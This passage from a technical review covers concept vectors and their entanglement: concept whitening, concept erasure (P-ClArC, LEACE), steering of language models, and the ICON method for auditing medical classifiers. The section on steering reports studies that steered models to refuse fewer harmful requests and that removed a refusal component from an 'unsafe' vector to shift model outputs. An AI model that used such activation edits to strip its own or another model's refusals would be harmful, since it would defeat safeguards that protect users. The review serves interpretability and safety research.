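The change altered the accuracy of four standard networks on Places365, a dataset of scenes, by at most 0.6 percentage points after one further epoch of training. The average cosine similarity between the activations of images that show different concepts fell from 0.74 to 0.05. It stayed at about 0.74 in a network that Chen and colleagues had trained with an extra loss to classify the concepts, so learning to tell concepts apart does not make their activations perpendicular. The new axes were also generally better than CAVs from the unmodified networks at ranking images of their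 concept above others.

An axis can still encode something other than the concept it is labelled with. When Chen and colleagues placed the module in the second layer, the images that scored highest for "airplane" showed white or grey objects against blue backgrounds, and a photograph of a blue bed ranked higher for "airplane" than for "bed". When they placed it in the sixteenth layer, the top images were all airplanes. They regard the second-layer result as a useful discovery about how the network approximates the concept, but a reader who relied on the axis's label would call it entanglement.

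Whitening also has trouble with related concepts, because it makes the scores on different axes uncorrelated even when the concepts are correlated in the data. If neckties and beards have a correlation of 0.44, and their two scores share the error equally, each score can have a correlation of at most 0.97 with its own label. For concepts with a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 0.85. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strong for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest giving each general topic a group of axes that may correlate with one another but not with the axes of other topics.

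#### What the whitened axes still reveal

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested whether the axes keep concepts apart. They trained a small network to decide whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 is less than 4, and aligned two axes with the concepts "is a 1" and "is a 2". In most runs only one axis aligned well, so they examined a run in which both did and which passed the three checks that Chen and colleagues had used. A second network, given the activations along any single axis, could identify a 1, a 2 or a 3 with more than 95% accuracy.

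This leak has two causes. First, the checks reduce each axis to one number per image, while the later layers receive a map of values over the grid, which can hold much more information. Second, uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other. For example, if one score is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and another is its square, their correlation is zero even though the first determines the second.

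The leak also distorted the explanation. The concepts "is a 1" and "is a 2" are equally important for the task, but the final layer gave their axes weights of 0.874 and 0.056. An analyst who read these weights as measures of importance would conclude that the network relies on 1s and almost ignores 2s. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend training that minimises the information the axes share, provided the concepts are independent.

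#### Successors

*Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapts concept whitening to concepts arranged in a hierarchy. Its 9,173 photographs show 21 kinds of agricultural object, such as apples, particular varieties of apple, and weeds. The rotation aligns each concept's examples with its own axis and with the axes of the concepts below it, so a photograph labelled "apple" should also score highly for the individual varieties. An extra loss keeps concepts with the same parent distinct, but closer to each other than to concepts with a different parent.

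In Dai and colleagues' plots, ordinary concept whitening scattered three varieties of apple among the other fruits, while their version grouped the apples together. ResNet50 accuracy was between 69.2% and 69.5% for all the versions, with a spread of more than three points between runs, so the new structure had no measurable effect on classification. The evidence that their version learns better concepts is mainly such plots and example images.

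Others have applied the technique to graph networks, which process molecules and crystals as sets of linked atoms. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) uses it for a family of crystals. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) uses it to predict the activity of molecules and reports no loss of accuracy. The limitations it lists are that someone must choose the concepts and that the method works better in networks with batch-normalisation layers to replace.

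After retraining, the axes describe the modified network, which may rely on beards more or less than the original did. An analyst who has to explain the decisions of a classifier already in use, such as a melanoma detector in a clinic, therefore still needs vectors from the original network.

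## Adding or removing a concept with an entangled vector

An analyst who suspects that a "necktie" vector also encodes beards can move the activations for a clean-shaven face along the vector, run the rest of the network, and look at everything that changes. This tests the vector more directly than a TCAV score, which is based on a much smaller step and doesn't show whether that step added necktie or beard.

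In the necktie model, the pattern vector is $u_1 + 0.4\,u_2$, so a step that adds one necktie also adds 0.4 of a beard, and a step 2.5 times as long adds a whole beard. Long steps make side effects easier to see, but they also produce activations unlike those of any real photograph, so the network's response may differ from its usual behaviour.

### Adding a necktie to a face

Erogullari and colleagues tried this in a diffusion autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and rebuilds the image from it. Part of the code holds the high-level content, and the rest holds random fine detail. They took an existing network trained on the CelebA faces and learned two sets of vectors for the content part: ordinary pattern vectors, and vectors learned with their penalty on overlap. They then added the "wearing necktie" vector to the codes of a few faces, at several step sizes, and decoded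 the results.

Both vectors gave the faces neckties. The ordinary vector also gave them moustaches and eyeglasses, while the penalised vector mostly did not. Both vectors went through the same decoder, so the difference cannot come from any tendency to draw moustaches on men in neckties that the decoder may have learned from celebrity photographs.

The evidence is a set of example images, with no count of how often the moustaches appeared. An attribute classifier could provide that count by scoring each face for neckties and moustaches before and after the step. Comparing vectors would require step sizes that make the neckties equally visible, since a vector that adds less necktie may also add less of everything else. Moustaches and eyeglasses are also among the 40 attributes the penalty covered, but CelebA has no label for suit jackets, so the penalty would not stop the "necktie" vector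 from adding one.

### Removing a timestamp

The second experiment removes a concept. Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40% of the images of blond people in CelebA and 0.5% of the others, then trained a VGG16 to recognise blond hair, expecting it to learn the timestamp as a shortcut. The images come from their heatmap test, so a white box also appears in half of those with a timestamp and a tenth of those without.

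They removed the timestamp with P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation), a method from *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019). P-ClArC inserts one extra step between two layers of a finished network. Let $v$ be the unit-length vector for the timestamp, $a$ the activations for an image, and $z$ the mean activations of images without a timestamp. The step replaces $a$ with

$$a' = a - \left[ v \cdot (a - z) \right] v .$$

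Every image then has the same score along $v$, so later layers can no longer use differences in that direction. An image without a timestamp should hardly change, because its score was already close to that of $z$.

The step also changes the image's score along any other unit vector $w$, by

$$w \cdot a' - w \cdot a = -\cos(v, w)\, \left[ v \cdot (a - z) \right] .$$

If the two vectors are perpendicular, removing the concept leaves every image's score along $w$ unchanged.

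The researchers measured accuracy on two test sets, a clean one with no added objects and an attacked one with a timestamp in every image. The unrepaired network did much worse on the attacked set, which confirms that it used the shortcut. P-ClArC with the ordinary vector improved attacked accuracy slightly and lowered clean accuracy considerably. With the penalised vector, the network did well on both sets. The researchers give these accuracies only in a chart.

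#### What the ordinary vector removed

Erogullari and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to suppressing concepts entangled with the timestamp. Suppressing the white box probably accounts for little of the loss, because the clean images contain no boxes, and suppressing blond hair is a more likely cause.

If 15% of the faces are blonde, 93% of the images with a timestamp show blond hair, compared with 10% of those without. A vector learned from all the images then has a co-occurrence gap of 0.84 for blond hair, against 0.4 for the box. With perpendicular directions of equal length, the pattern vector is

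$$p = u_{\text{time}} + 0.84\, u_{\text{blond}} + 0.4\, u_{\text{box}} .$$

Suppose blond hair and a timestamp each raise the classifier's score by 1, and boxes have no effect. After P-ClArC with this vector, a timestamp raises the score by only 0.01, but blond hair raises it by only 0.17. The step removes 38% of the blond signal. It also subtracts 0.45 of a timestamp from a blond image, relative to a non-blond one, which lowers the score by another 0.45. P-ClArC therefore removes the shortcut, but also most of the evidence the classifier needs on either test set.

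The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* suggests learning the artefact's vector from images of a single class as a precaution. Among blonde images, the gap for blond hair is zero and only the overlap with the box remains. If Erogullari and colleagues learned their ordinary vector from both classes, a vector learned only from blonde images would have been a stronger baseline. The penalty would still have an advantage where the artefact overlaps with concepts that vary within the class.

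According to the same study, P-ClArC changes every image, even those without the artefact, and applies the same projection to all classes, although a shortcut for one class may be legitimate evidence for another.

*Reactive Model Correction* (2024) limits the damage by making the correction conditional, for example on whether the artefact contributed to the prediction. Images without a timestamp would then mostly be left unchanged. When the correction is applied, a vector that entangles the timestamp with blond hair would still remove both.

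### Removing a concept with probes

Language model researchers met this problem earlier, when they tried to stop classifiers from using information such as an author's gender. One common method, null-space projection, trains a linear probe for the concept and removes the component of the activations along the probe's weights. It then trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* proved that concept removal can fail even when the activations keep the concept and the main task in separate features, and the concept's features alone separate its two classes perfectly. A widest-margin probe will still use the task features if they also separate the examples nearest its boundary, because using them widens the margin between those examples and the boundary.

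Suppose a classifier predicts profession from one feature and ignores a second feature, which encodes gender. The probe for gender has weights of 0.6 on profession and 0.8 on gender. Two people both have a profession value of 1, but their gender values are 2 and −2. Projecting out the probe's direction once changes their profession values to −0.32 and 1.6, so the classifier, which was fair before the removal, now unfairly puts them in different professions.

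The experiments started from classifiers trained not to use the concept, so removing it correctly should not have changed their predictions. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on three tasks and built a fourth task from synthetic text. They varied how often the concept label agreed with the task label, from half the time (no correlation) to always.

On the synthetic text, accuracy eventually fell to chance at every level of correlation, and it fell faster when the correlation was higher. On MultiNLI, where the concept was the presence of negation words, it fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero. On two Twitter tasks with correlated labels, it fell below 60%. Each projection shrinks the activations, so enough projections will destroy any representation. But the faster drop at higher correlations, together with the proof, is strong evidence that entanglement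 contributes to the damage.

Stopping the removal early is not a safe solution. In one synthetic run, accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By then, changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began.

The result also undermines amnesic probing, in which researchers remove a concept and infer that the model was using it if performance drops. Here performance dropped for models that weren't using the concept.

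### Exact erasure still has a cost

Null-space projection needs many rounds because each round removes only the directions that one linear classifier uses. *LEACE* (2023) removes in one step everything a linear classifier could use to predict the concept. It proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept, so making the averages equal is enough.

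Many edits would do this, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least on average. For a yes-or-no concept, its formula simplifies to

$$a' = a - \frac{w \cdot (a - \mu)}{w \cdot p}\; p , \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1} p ,$$

where $p$ is the pattern vector, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the activations. The filter $w$ measures how much of the concept is present, and the edit then removes that amount along the pattern. P-ClArC uses one vector for both jobs.

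The guarantee is that no linear classifier can predict the erased label from any feature in the activations. If beards are more common among men with neckties, a linear classifier can use beards to guess at neckties, so erasing "necktie" must also interfere with "beard". In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that when two yes-or-no labels are associated, no edit can hide one from every linear classifier and leave a linear score for the other that is both informative and unaffected by the hidden label.

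The necktie example shows why. Suppose a beard score is 1 for a beard and 0 for none, regardless of neckties. Its average is 0.5 among people with neckties and 0.1 among the rest, and LEACE must make the two averages equal. The smallest correction subtracts 0.4, the difference in how common beards are in the two groups, from the score of everyone with a necktie. A bearded man in a necktie now scores 0.6 and a clean-shaven one −0.4, so erasing the necktie concept has made the beard score depend on neckties.

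He and colleagues tested this on image embeddings, the activations that hospitals and others share instead of the images. They used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to hide was the chest tube used to treat it. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

Their formula predicts the loss in AUROC from the gap. Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and it ranks a sick patient above a healthy one 90% of the time when both have a tube or neither does. After erasure, it ranks a sick patient with a tube above a healthy patient without one only 62% of the time. Such pairs make up 39% of all comparisons, so the overall AUROC falls to about 0.79. Across 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, the predicted losses tracked the measured ones.

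LEACE also left enough information for a classifier to detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues therefore modified the method to equalise the averages for patients with and without tubes separately within each diagnosis group. This keeps any information about tubes that can be predicted from the diagnosis. Their version recovered most of the lost linear accuracy, and about as much tube information remained within each diagnosis as with LEACE. Learning a timestamp vector from blonde images alone applies the same idea by holding hair colour fixed.

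In their proof, the loss comes from the association between the labels, so it would occur even in a network that represented tubes and collapsed lungs along perpendicular directions.

### Side effects of steering language models

Steering a language model means adding a concept vector to its activations, or removing one from them, as it generates text. The vector is often a pattern vector learned from text with and without some property. Side effects are common, but most measurements of them don't show whether the vector is the cause.

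In the broadest survey, *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) used five methods to steer Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards refusing fewer harmful requests, making fewer things up, or showing less bias. They then measured all the other behaviours in a collection of 18 datasets.

Social behaviours such as flattery were the most vulnerable, with declines of up to 76%. Suppressing refusals lowered scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against made-up answers moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average, so general damage to the models is unlikely to explain these effects.

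Siu and colleagues call these changes entanglement, but they define it by its outcome, as the root mean square change in all the behaviours they did not target, so an improvement counts as much as a decline. They call their analysis descriptive and offer superposition only as a hypothesis. Steering only when a prompt resembled a chosen condition, much like reactive correction in image classifiers, reduced the side effects for most target behaviours but didn't eliminate them.

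*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) steers a model along one of two cultural dimensions and measures the side effect as the shift on the other dimension divided by the shift on the target. This ratio was between 0.72 and 0.81 across the models tested. A necktie vector with a gap of 0.4 would have a ratio of 0.4. Like the survey, this method observes the side effect in the model's answers, so it doesn't identify the cause. The vector may mix the two dimensions, or the model may treat them as related even if the vector encodes only one.

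*Stories in Space* (2026) comes closer to an explanation by comparing the spillover between steered concepts with the distance between them in a map of the model's beliefs. The correlation was 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for story themes, so distance accounts for about 42% and 18% of the variation in spillover, respectively. This links side effects to how the model arranges concepts, but each domain had only six concepts, and the correlation doesn't rule out other causes.

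*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues from geometry that features whose directions are not perpendicular cannot change independently. As an example, it cites an earlier finding that steering towards positive sentiment made models refuse fewer harmful requests. The argument assumes that later layers read each feature along its own direction. If they instead read each feature with a filter perpendicular to the other's direction, moving along one direction doesn't change the reading of the other feature, so overlap alone doesn't guarantee side effects.

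The most direct evidence that a steering vector itself mixes concepts comes from decomposing one. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) paired each activation from the positive text with the most similar one from the negative text. They trained a sparse autoencoder with only 16 features on the differences, then steered a model with each feature's direction to see its effect.

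A vector for medical text, learned by contrasting it with general instructions, separated into parts such as cell signalling, treatment, research findings and disease. A language model named the concept that steering at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B had added to each answer. The average similarity between these names was 0.21 for the whole vector and 0.33 for its parts. The parts were more consistent in seven of eight settings, and in the eighth the whole vector was already narrow.

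Hiramatsu and colleagues learned an "unsafe" vector from unsafe answers minus safe ones. They found that it also contained a component for refusing requests or calling them illegal, probably because text about dangerous subjects often mentions the law. In three of four combinations of model and layer, steering with the whole vector made the models no more likely to comply with harmful requests. After the researchers subtracted the refusal component, steering clearly changed the models' answers at the middle layer, but changed them little or not at all at a later one.

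Only the vector changed between the two conditions, so the unexpected behaviour came from a second concept encoded in the vector, at least at the middle layer. The experiment does not show whether the examples or the model caused this entanglement. Relearning the vector from safe and unsafe answers that mention the law equally often would help to distinguish these causes.

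## Dividing a layer's variance among correlated concepts

The methods described so far learn one vector per concept and then try to keep other concepts out of it. An analyst with labels for many concepts can instead analyse them together and estimate how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept accounts for when the others are included. Rane and colleagues do this with Independent Canonical Concepts (ICON), which they built to audit medical classifiers for shortcuts such as a microscope lens in the picture or the patient's sex.

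### Omitted-variable bias

Statisticians call the tilt in the necktie vector omitted-variable bias. Suppose an outcome equals $bx + cz$ plus noise, and $z$ rises by $f$ on average when $x$ rises by 1. A regression on $x$ alone estimates $b + cf$ instead of $b$, because it attributes to $x$ the effect of the part of $z$ that varies with $x$. The bias, $cf$, disappears only if $z$ has no effect on the outcome or is uncorrelated with $x$.

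Regressing the activations on the necktie label alone gives the pattern vector. Here $z$ is the beard label and $f$ is the co-occurrence gap of 0.4, so the regression returns $u_1 + 0.4\,u_2$. Adding the beard label to the regression gives $u_1$ for neckties and $u_2$ for beards, regardless of the gap. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that when effects are additive, whatever their shape, a network trained on $x$ alone learns the effect of $x$ plus the average effect of the omitted variables at that value of $x$.

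The correction makes the estimates noisier. When two labels have correlation $r$, the noise variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of $1/(1 - r^2)$. This factor is 1.24 for the necktie photographs, where $r$ is 0.44, and about 10 when $r$ is 0.95.

Rane and colleagues attribute the false positives of probes and CAVs, which examine one concept at a time, to this bias. Earlier, *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2020) tried to remove confounding from concept vectors by first correcting them with the class labels. ICON analyzes all the concepts and the class label together.

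### Splitting the variance that two concepts share

Suppose a network's score for Santa Claus is the beard label plus half the necktie label plus noise, with both labels rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Beards contribute 1 to the variance of the score, neckties 0.25 and noise 0.31. The correlation of 0.44 between the labels adds another 0.44, for a total of 2. The data don't determine how to divide this shared 0.44 between beards and neckties.

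*Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007) gives formulas for dividing explained variance between two variables. If the variables have effects $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and correlation $r$, and the first variable enters the regression first, it is assigned $(\beta_1 + \beta_2 r)^2$ and the second is assigned $\beta_2^2 (1 - r^2)$. These amounts are called sequential, or Type I, sums of squares.

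| How the variance is divided | Beards | Neckties | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone | 74% | 44% | – |
| Beards first, then neckties | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| Neckties first, then beards | 40% | 44% | 16% |
| Average of the two orders | 57% | 27% | 16% |
| Only what each adds to the other | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The first row counts the shared variance twice, so its percentages add up to more than 100%. The last row assigns the shared variance to neither concept. ICON uses the second row, which assigns all of the shared variance to the stronger concept.

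The choice works well in this example. ICON assigns neckties 10% of the variance, close to the 12.5% (0.25 of 2 units) they would contribute if beards stayed as they are and neckties varied independently of them. But this share depends on the photographs as well as the network. If the correlation between the labels were 0.9, it would fall to 2%, even though the network would use neckties exactly as before. A weaker concept that matters can therefore receive almost none of the variance when it usually appears with a stronger one.

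Grömping warns that letting the data pick a single order of variables can produce "quite arbitrary allocations". In a later review, *Variable importance in regression models* (2015), she calls sequential shares unacceptable because they depend on the order, except in the rare cases where the variables have a natural one. The usual alternative is to average each variable's shares over all orders, which equals the Shapley value from game theory. This average gives a share even to a variable with no effect of its own if it is correlated with one that has an effect.

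Grömping defends giving a share of the variance to a concept that adds nothing once the others are in the regression, when the causes are unknown. For example, if a network judges age only by grey hair, a person's age adds nothing once hair colour is in the regression, but making the person older would still change the network's output. Whether age should get a share depends on the question the analyst is asking. Grömping also finds no convincing theoretical basis for any of the measures she reviews.

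Rane and colleagues present their rule as a convention, chosen because an audit that wrongly flags dozens of concepts is of little use. No rule helps when two concepts always occur together, because the data contain no information to distinguish them. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) calls estimating the importance of one such variable "an impossible inferential task". ICON would give all the shared variance to one of the two concepts, and averaging would split it equally between them.

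### How ICON computes the shares

A layer has thousands of activations, and there may be dozens of labels. ICON first uses partial least squares to reduce both to a few matched pairs of scores.

Let $H$ be a table with one row per image and one column per activation. Let $C'$ be a table with the same rows and one column per concept label, plus columns for the class label. The analyst rescales every column to mean 0 and variance 1. Partial least squares then looks for a list of weights $u$ for the activations and a list $v$ for the labels, each of length one, that make the covariance

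$$\mathrm{Cov}(Hu,\; C'v)$$

as large as possible. In scikit-learn's *Cross decomposition*, the guide to the software that ICON extends, the weights come from the leading singular vectors of the matrix $H^\top C'$. The column $C'v$ is a mixture of labels, and $Hu$ is the activation score that follows this mixture most strongly.

The method subtracts from $H$ everything $Hu$ predicts, and from $C'$ everything $C'v$ predicts. It then finds the next pair in what remains, and stops when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the two tables. Because of the subtraction, the activation scores of different pairs are uncorrelated, so their variances add without overlap.

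Each activation score is then divided among the original labels as in the Santa Claus example. ICON orders the labels by their squared weights in $v$, largest first, and adds them to a regression one at a time. Each label receives the variance it adds. Its importance for the layer is the sum over all pairs,

$$\mathrm{Imp}(c_k) = \sum_i \frac{\|\gamma_i\|^2\, \Delta SS_{i,k}}{\mathrm{Var}(H)} ,$$

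where $\Delta SS_{i,k}$ is the variance that label $k$ adds in score $i$, and $\gamma_i$ lists how strongly each activation follows that score. All the importances, together with an unexplained share, add up to 1.

ICON also estimates the unexplained share of a layer's variance, which is useful and which probes and CAVs don't provide. If thirty concepts account for 10% of a layer's variance, most of what the layer encodes either lies outside the list or is encoded in a way that a linear method can't detect. ICON doesn't distinguish between these two cases. The common scale also lets the analyst follow a concept from layer to layer.

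### A simulation with known answers

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on ToyBrains, a program that draws simple images from 16 adjustable attributes. They defined 100 concepts, of which only 15 affect the images. Two of those 15 also affect the outcome that the network learns to predict, so they act as shortcuts. Of the other 85, three affect only the outcome, 22 are independent of everything, and 60 are each correlated with one of the first 15 at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The attribute that carries the real signal has no label, like an unknown sign of disease, so the methods can detect it only through the outcome.

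They trained 90 networks and computed the true importance of each concept by varying it and measuring how much of a layer's variance this produced. Each method then received 500 images with labels for 30 of the concepts. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true shares. An error of 0.34 means the method assigned 34% of the total importance to the wrong concepts.

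| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 (each concept alone) |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 (only what each concept adds) |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (only what each concept adds) |

As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance assigned to irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with a linear probe and at most 1.2 with ICON. The method that counts only what each concept adds was also insensitive to the correlation, but it needed about 5,000 images to match ICON's accuracy in the last hidden layer, while ICON levelled off at about 250. Needing fewer images matters in medicine because labels are scarce.

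The experiment favours ICON because it defines a concept's true importance as a share of variance, which is also what ICON's scores measure. The scores of probes and CAVs are on a different scale, and Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this difference accounts for some of those methods' measured error.

Each spurious concept was also correlated with only one real concept, and always imperfectly, so it could rarely look stronger than the real one. Suppose instead that a score is the sum of the labels for beards and eyeglasses, which are uncorrelated with each other, and that neckties have a correlation of 0.6 with both. Neckties then have a covariance of 1.2 with the score, compared with 1 for each real cause. ICON would enter neckties first and assign them 72% of the variance, although the score does not depend on them. Regressing the score on all three labels would give neckties a coefficient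 of zero. In medical data, a variable such as income may well be correlated with several real causes.

### The skin-lesion audit

Rane and colleagues also ran ICON on the skin-cancer classifier trained on images without a microscope lens, using the same nine image sets, in which the lens is increasingly correlated with melanoma. In every set, ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the total importance it assigned to the 18 concepts and classes in the last two layers. The linear probe gave it 12%, more than twice an equal share, and the CAV scores rose and fell without following the correlation.

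They repeated the test with a timestamp that no network had seen, in a classifier that did rely on the lens, and raised the correlation between the timestamp and the lens to as high as 0.95. ICON's score again stayed below 1%. The pattern vector's score stayed near 9%, and the classifier vector's varied between 0.5% and 11% across sets of images. These scores come from TCAV, which counts only signs, so even a small tilt towards the lens can affect them.

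They treat the true importance as zero because the artefact was absent from the networks' training images. That is plausible but not certain, since a network can respond to a dark ring even if its training images contained none. Comparing the output for each image with and without the inserted lens would show whether these networks do.

To test whether ICON also finds shortcuts that exist, Rane and colleagues trained ten networks on data in which the lens appeared in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images. The importance ICON assigned to the lens at the output rose from about 0 to 43%, roughly in line with the accuracy each network gained from the lens. Even in the clean network, the early layers encoded the lens because it was visible in the images, but the later layers filtered it out. In a network trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images, it was still present at the output.

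However, all ten networks were audited on the same images, in which the correlation between lens and melanoma was only 0.30. The tests with high correlations used artefacts that the networks ignored. So no test combined a real shortcut with a high correlation, which is where the convention is most likely to fail. If the lens appears almost only in melanoma images, the melanoma label may absorb the variance they share, and the shortcut may look smaller than it is.

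The percentages also cover only the variance that the labels explain. The 18 labels left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained in every hidden layer, and around half at the output.

### Two studies of brain scans

In real medical data nobody knows the true answer, so Rane and colleagues checked ICON's findings with other methods. They used scans from UK Biobank, a large health study of British adults, with 30 labelled concepts including blood pressure, income and the position of the scanner table.

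#### Binge drinking

One network learned to tell binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. By ICON's estimate, sex explained about 40% of the variance at the network's output, and drinking explained almost no additional variance. The linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it identified drinking, body mass index and past addiction as well. These results don't show whether the network had learned anything about drinking itself.

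The researchers then trained a network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%, a loss of about two thirds of the margin over chance, which supports the finding that sex was the main shortcut. The remaining 3.3 points are a little over two standard errors for a test set of 1,200 people, so they could be a weak but real signal. That signal would be hard to see in a variance decomposition, because this accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.07 between prediction and outcome, which is less than half a percent of the variance.

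#### Brain age

The other network predicted a person's age from a scan, with an average error of 2.9 years. Researchers hope that the brain-age gap, the difference between predicted and actual age, reveals disease. The gap would be misleading if the predictions depended on factors such as scanner settings.

ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the predictions to age and less than 1% to all the other concepts together. The probe ranked employment status highest after age, followed by sex and reaction time. A probe at the output tests whether the predicted age reveals a person's employment status, which it will for any good predictor of age, because retired people are older.

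Rane and colleagues interpret the remaining, unexplained 22% as a sign that the concept list is inadequate, but some of it is unavoidable because people of the same age get different predictions. Those differences make up the brain-age gap. By this measure, the 30 concepts account for less than 5% of the variation that age does not explain.

The researchers tested the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, eight in total. They drew pairs of test sets with the same ages, one in which a concept was uncorrelated with age and one in which it kept its usual correlation. A network that used the concept as a stand-in for age should do worse on the uncorrelated set. For six concepts, the average error differed by at most 0.07 years between the two sets, and no difference was significant. The researchers could not build such sets for the other two, scan date and employment status.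 For instance, the youngest group contained no retired people. The check therefore does not test the probe's top finding.

#### Conditional independence tests

The other check was a conditional independence test of whether the predicted age depends on a concept among people who are alike in actual age and in the other seven concepts. *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images* (2024) writes the null hypothesis as $X \perp\!\!\!\perp Y \mid Z$, meaning that $X$ gives no further information about $Y$ once $Z$ is known.

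Rane and colleagues used the generalised covariance measure, introduced in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018). It predicts $X$ from $Z$ and $Y$ from $Z$ in two separate regressions, then tests whether their errors are correlated. With beards as $Z$, for example, it would test whether men whose neckties are unexpected given their beards also get a higher network score than their beards predict.

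| Concept | ICON's share of the output | Largest P value in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 0.004 | below 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Frequency of drinking | 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 0.001 | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.001 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| Sex | 0.000 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | 0.000 | 0.15 |

The significance threshold was 0.00625 after correcting for tests of eight concepts. The three concepts that passed were those ICON ranked highest after age, and Rane and colleagues take this as a sign that even ICON's tiny scores reflect real dependencies. The agreement is less exact than it looks, because blood pressure narrowly missed the threshold and ICON's scores for ranks two to five all round to 0.001. The stronger evidence is that employment status and sex, the probe's top two concepts, showed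 no dependence beyond age.

Shah and Peters also proved that when $Z$ is continuous, no test can keep false alarms rare for every possible distribution and still detect any real dependence better than chance. A usable test therefore needs assumptions, and theirs requires the two regressions to be accurate enough. In the brain-age study, predictions follow age closely, so if the regressions removed the effect of age imperfectly, the test could report a false dependence for any concept that changes with age.

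### What a share of variance leaves out

A concept can account for little of a layer's variance and still matter a great deal to the network. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify inputs by two features, one simple and one complicated. It made no errors on new inputs for either feature. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for more than half of the variance and the complicated one for about 5%, yet the network used both in the same way, through one final linear step.

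ICON would give these features very different shares. A concept's share therefore shows how much of a layer's activity varies with the concept, and a small share in a hidden layer isn't evidence that the network ignores it. Shares are safest to interpret at the output, where the variance is in the prediction itself. Rane and colleagues advise examining shares across the whole sequence of layers.

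Like probes and CAVs, ICON assumes that the layer encodes each concept linearly. Any variance it misses because a concept is encoded nonlinearly is counted in the unexplained share, along with variance from unlabelled concepts.

Missing labels do more harm than that, because they bring back omitted-variable bias. In the Santa Claus example, without the beard label, ICON would attribute 44% of the variance to neckties instead of 10%. The unexplained share would rise to 56%, but an analyst could not tell from that figure that part of the 44% belonged to something else. ICON's results therefore depend on its list of labels, and a hospital's list may well omit an important confounder. For this reason, and because the method observes the network without changing it, Rane and colleagues recommend following up its findings with targeted tests.

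### Why ICON gives no vector for "necktie"

Each pair of scores has a direction in activation space, the weights $u$, but that direction corresponds to a mixture of labels. Suppose a layer has one activation that records neckties and another that records beards, both without noise. If the labels have a correlation of 0.44, the first pair weights neckties and beards equally, so its direction lies halfway between the two activations. The second pair is neckties minus beards. Neither direction represents neckties or beards alone, and the first is as entangled as the vector learned when every necktie appears with a beard.

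The division of credit is also unstable here. The layer represents the two labels with equal weights, so chance in the sample determines which one gets the larger share. The shares come out as 60% and 40% or as 72% and 28%.

The mixtures are still useful because the weights $v$ show which concepts the analysis cannot easily separate. Rane and colleagues suggest that steering a network along ICON's directions might cause fewer side effects than steering along CAVs, but they haven't tested this. In the example, steering along the first direction would add beard and necktie in equal amounts.

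Ordinary regression of the activations on all the labels gives a direction for neckties alone. In the two-activation layer, it recovers the necktie and beard activations exactly. The necktie direction also keeps the usual meaning of a pattern vector, which is the change in activations when only the necktie changes. Rane and colleagues compared this regression with other methods. They scored only its importance estimates, which become unstable when labels are strongly correlated, and did not test its directions.
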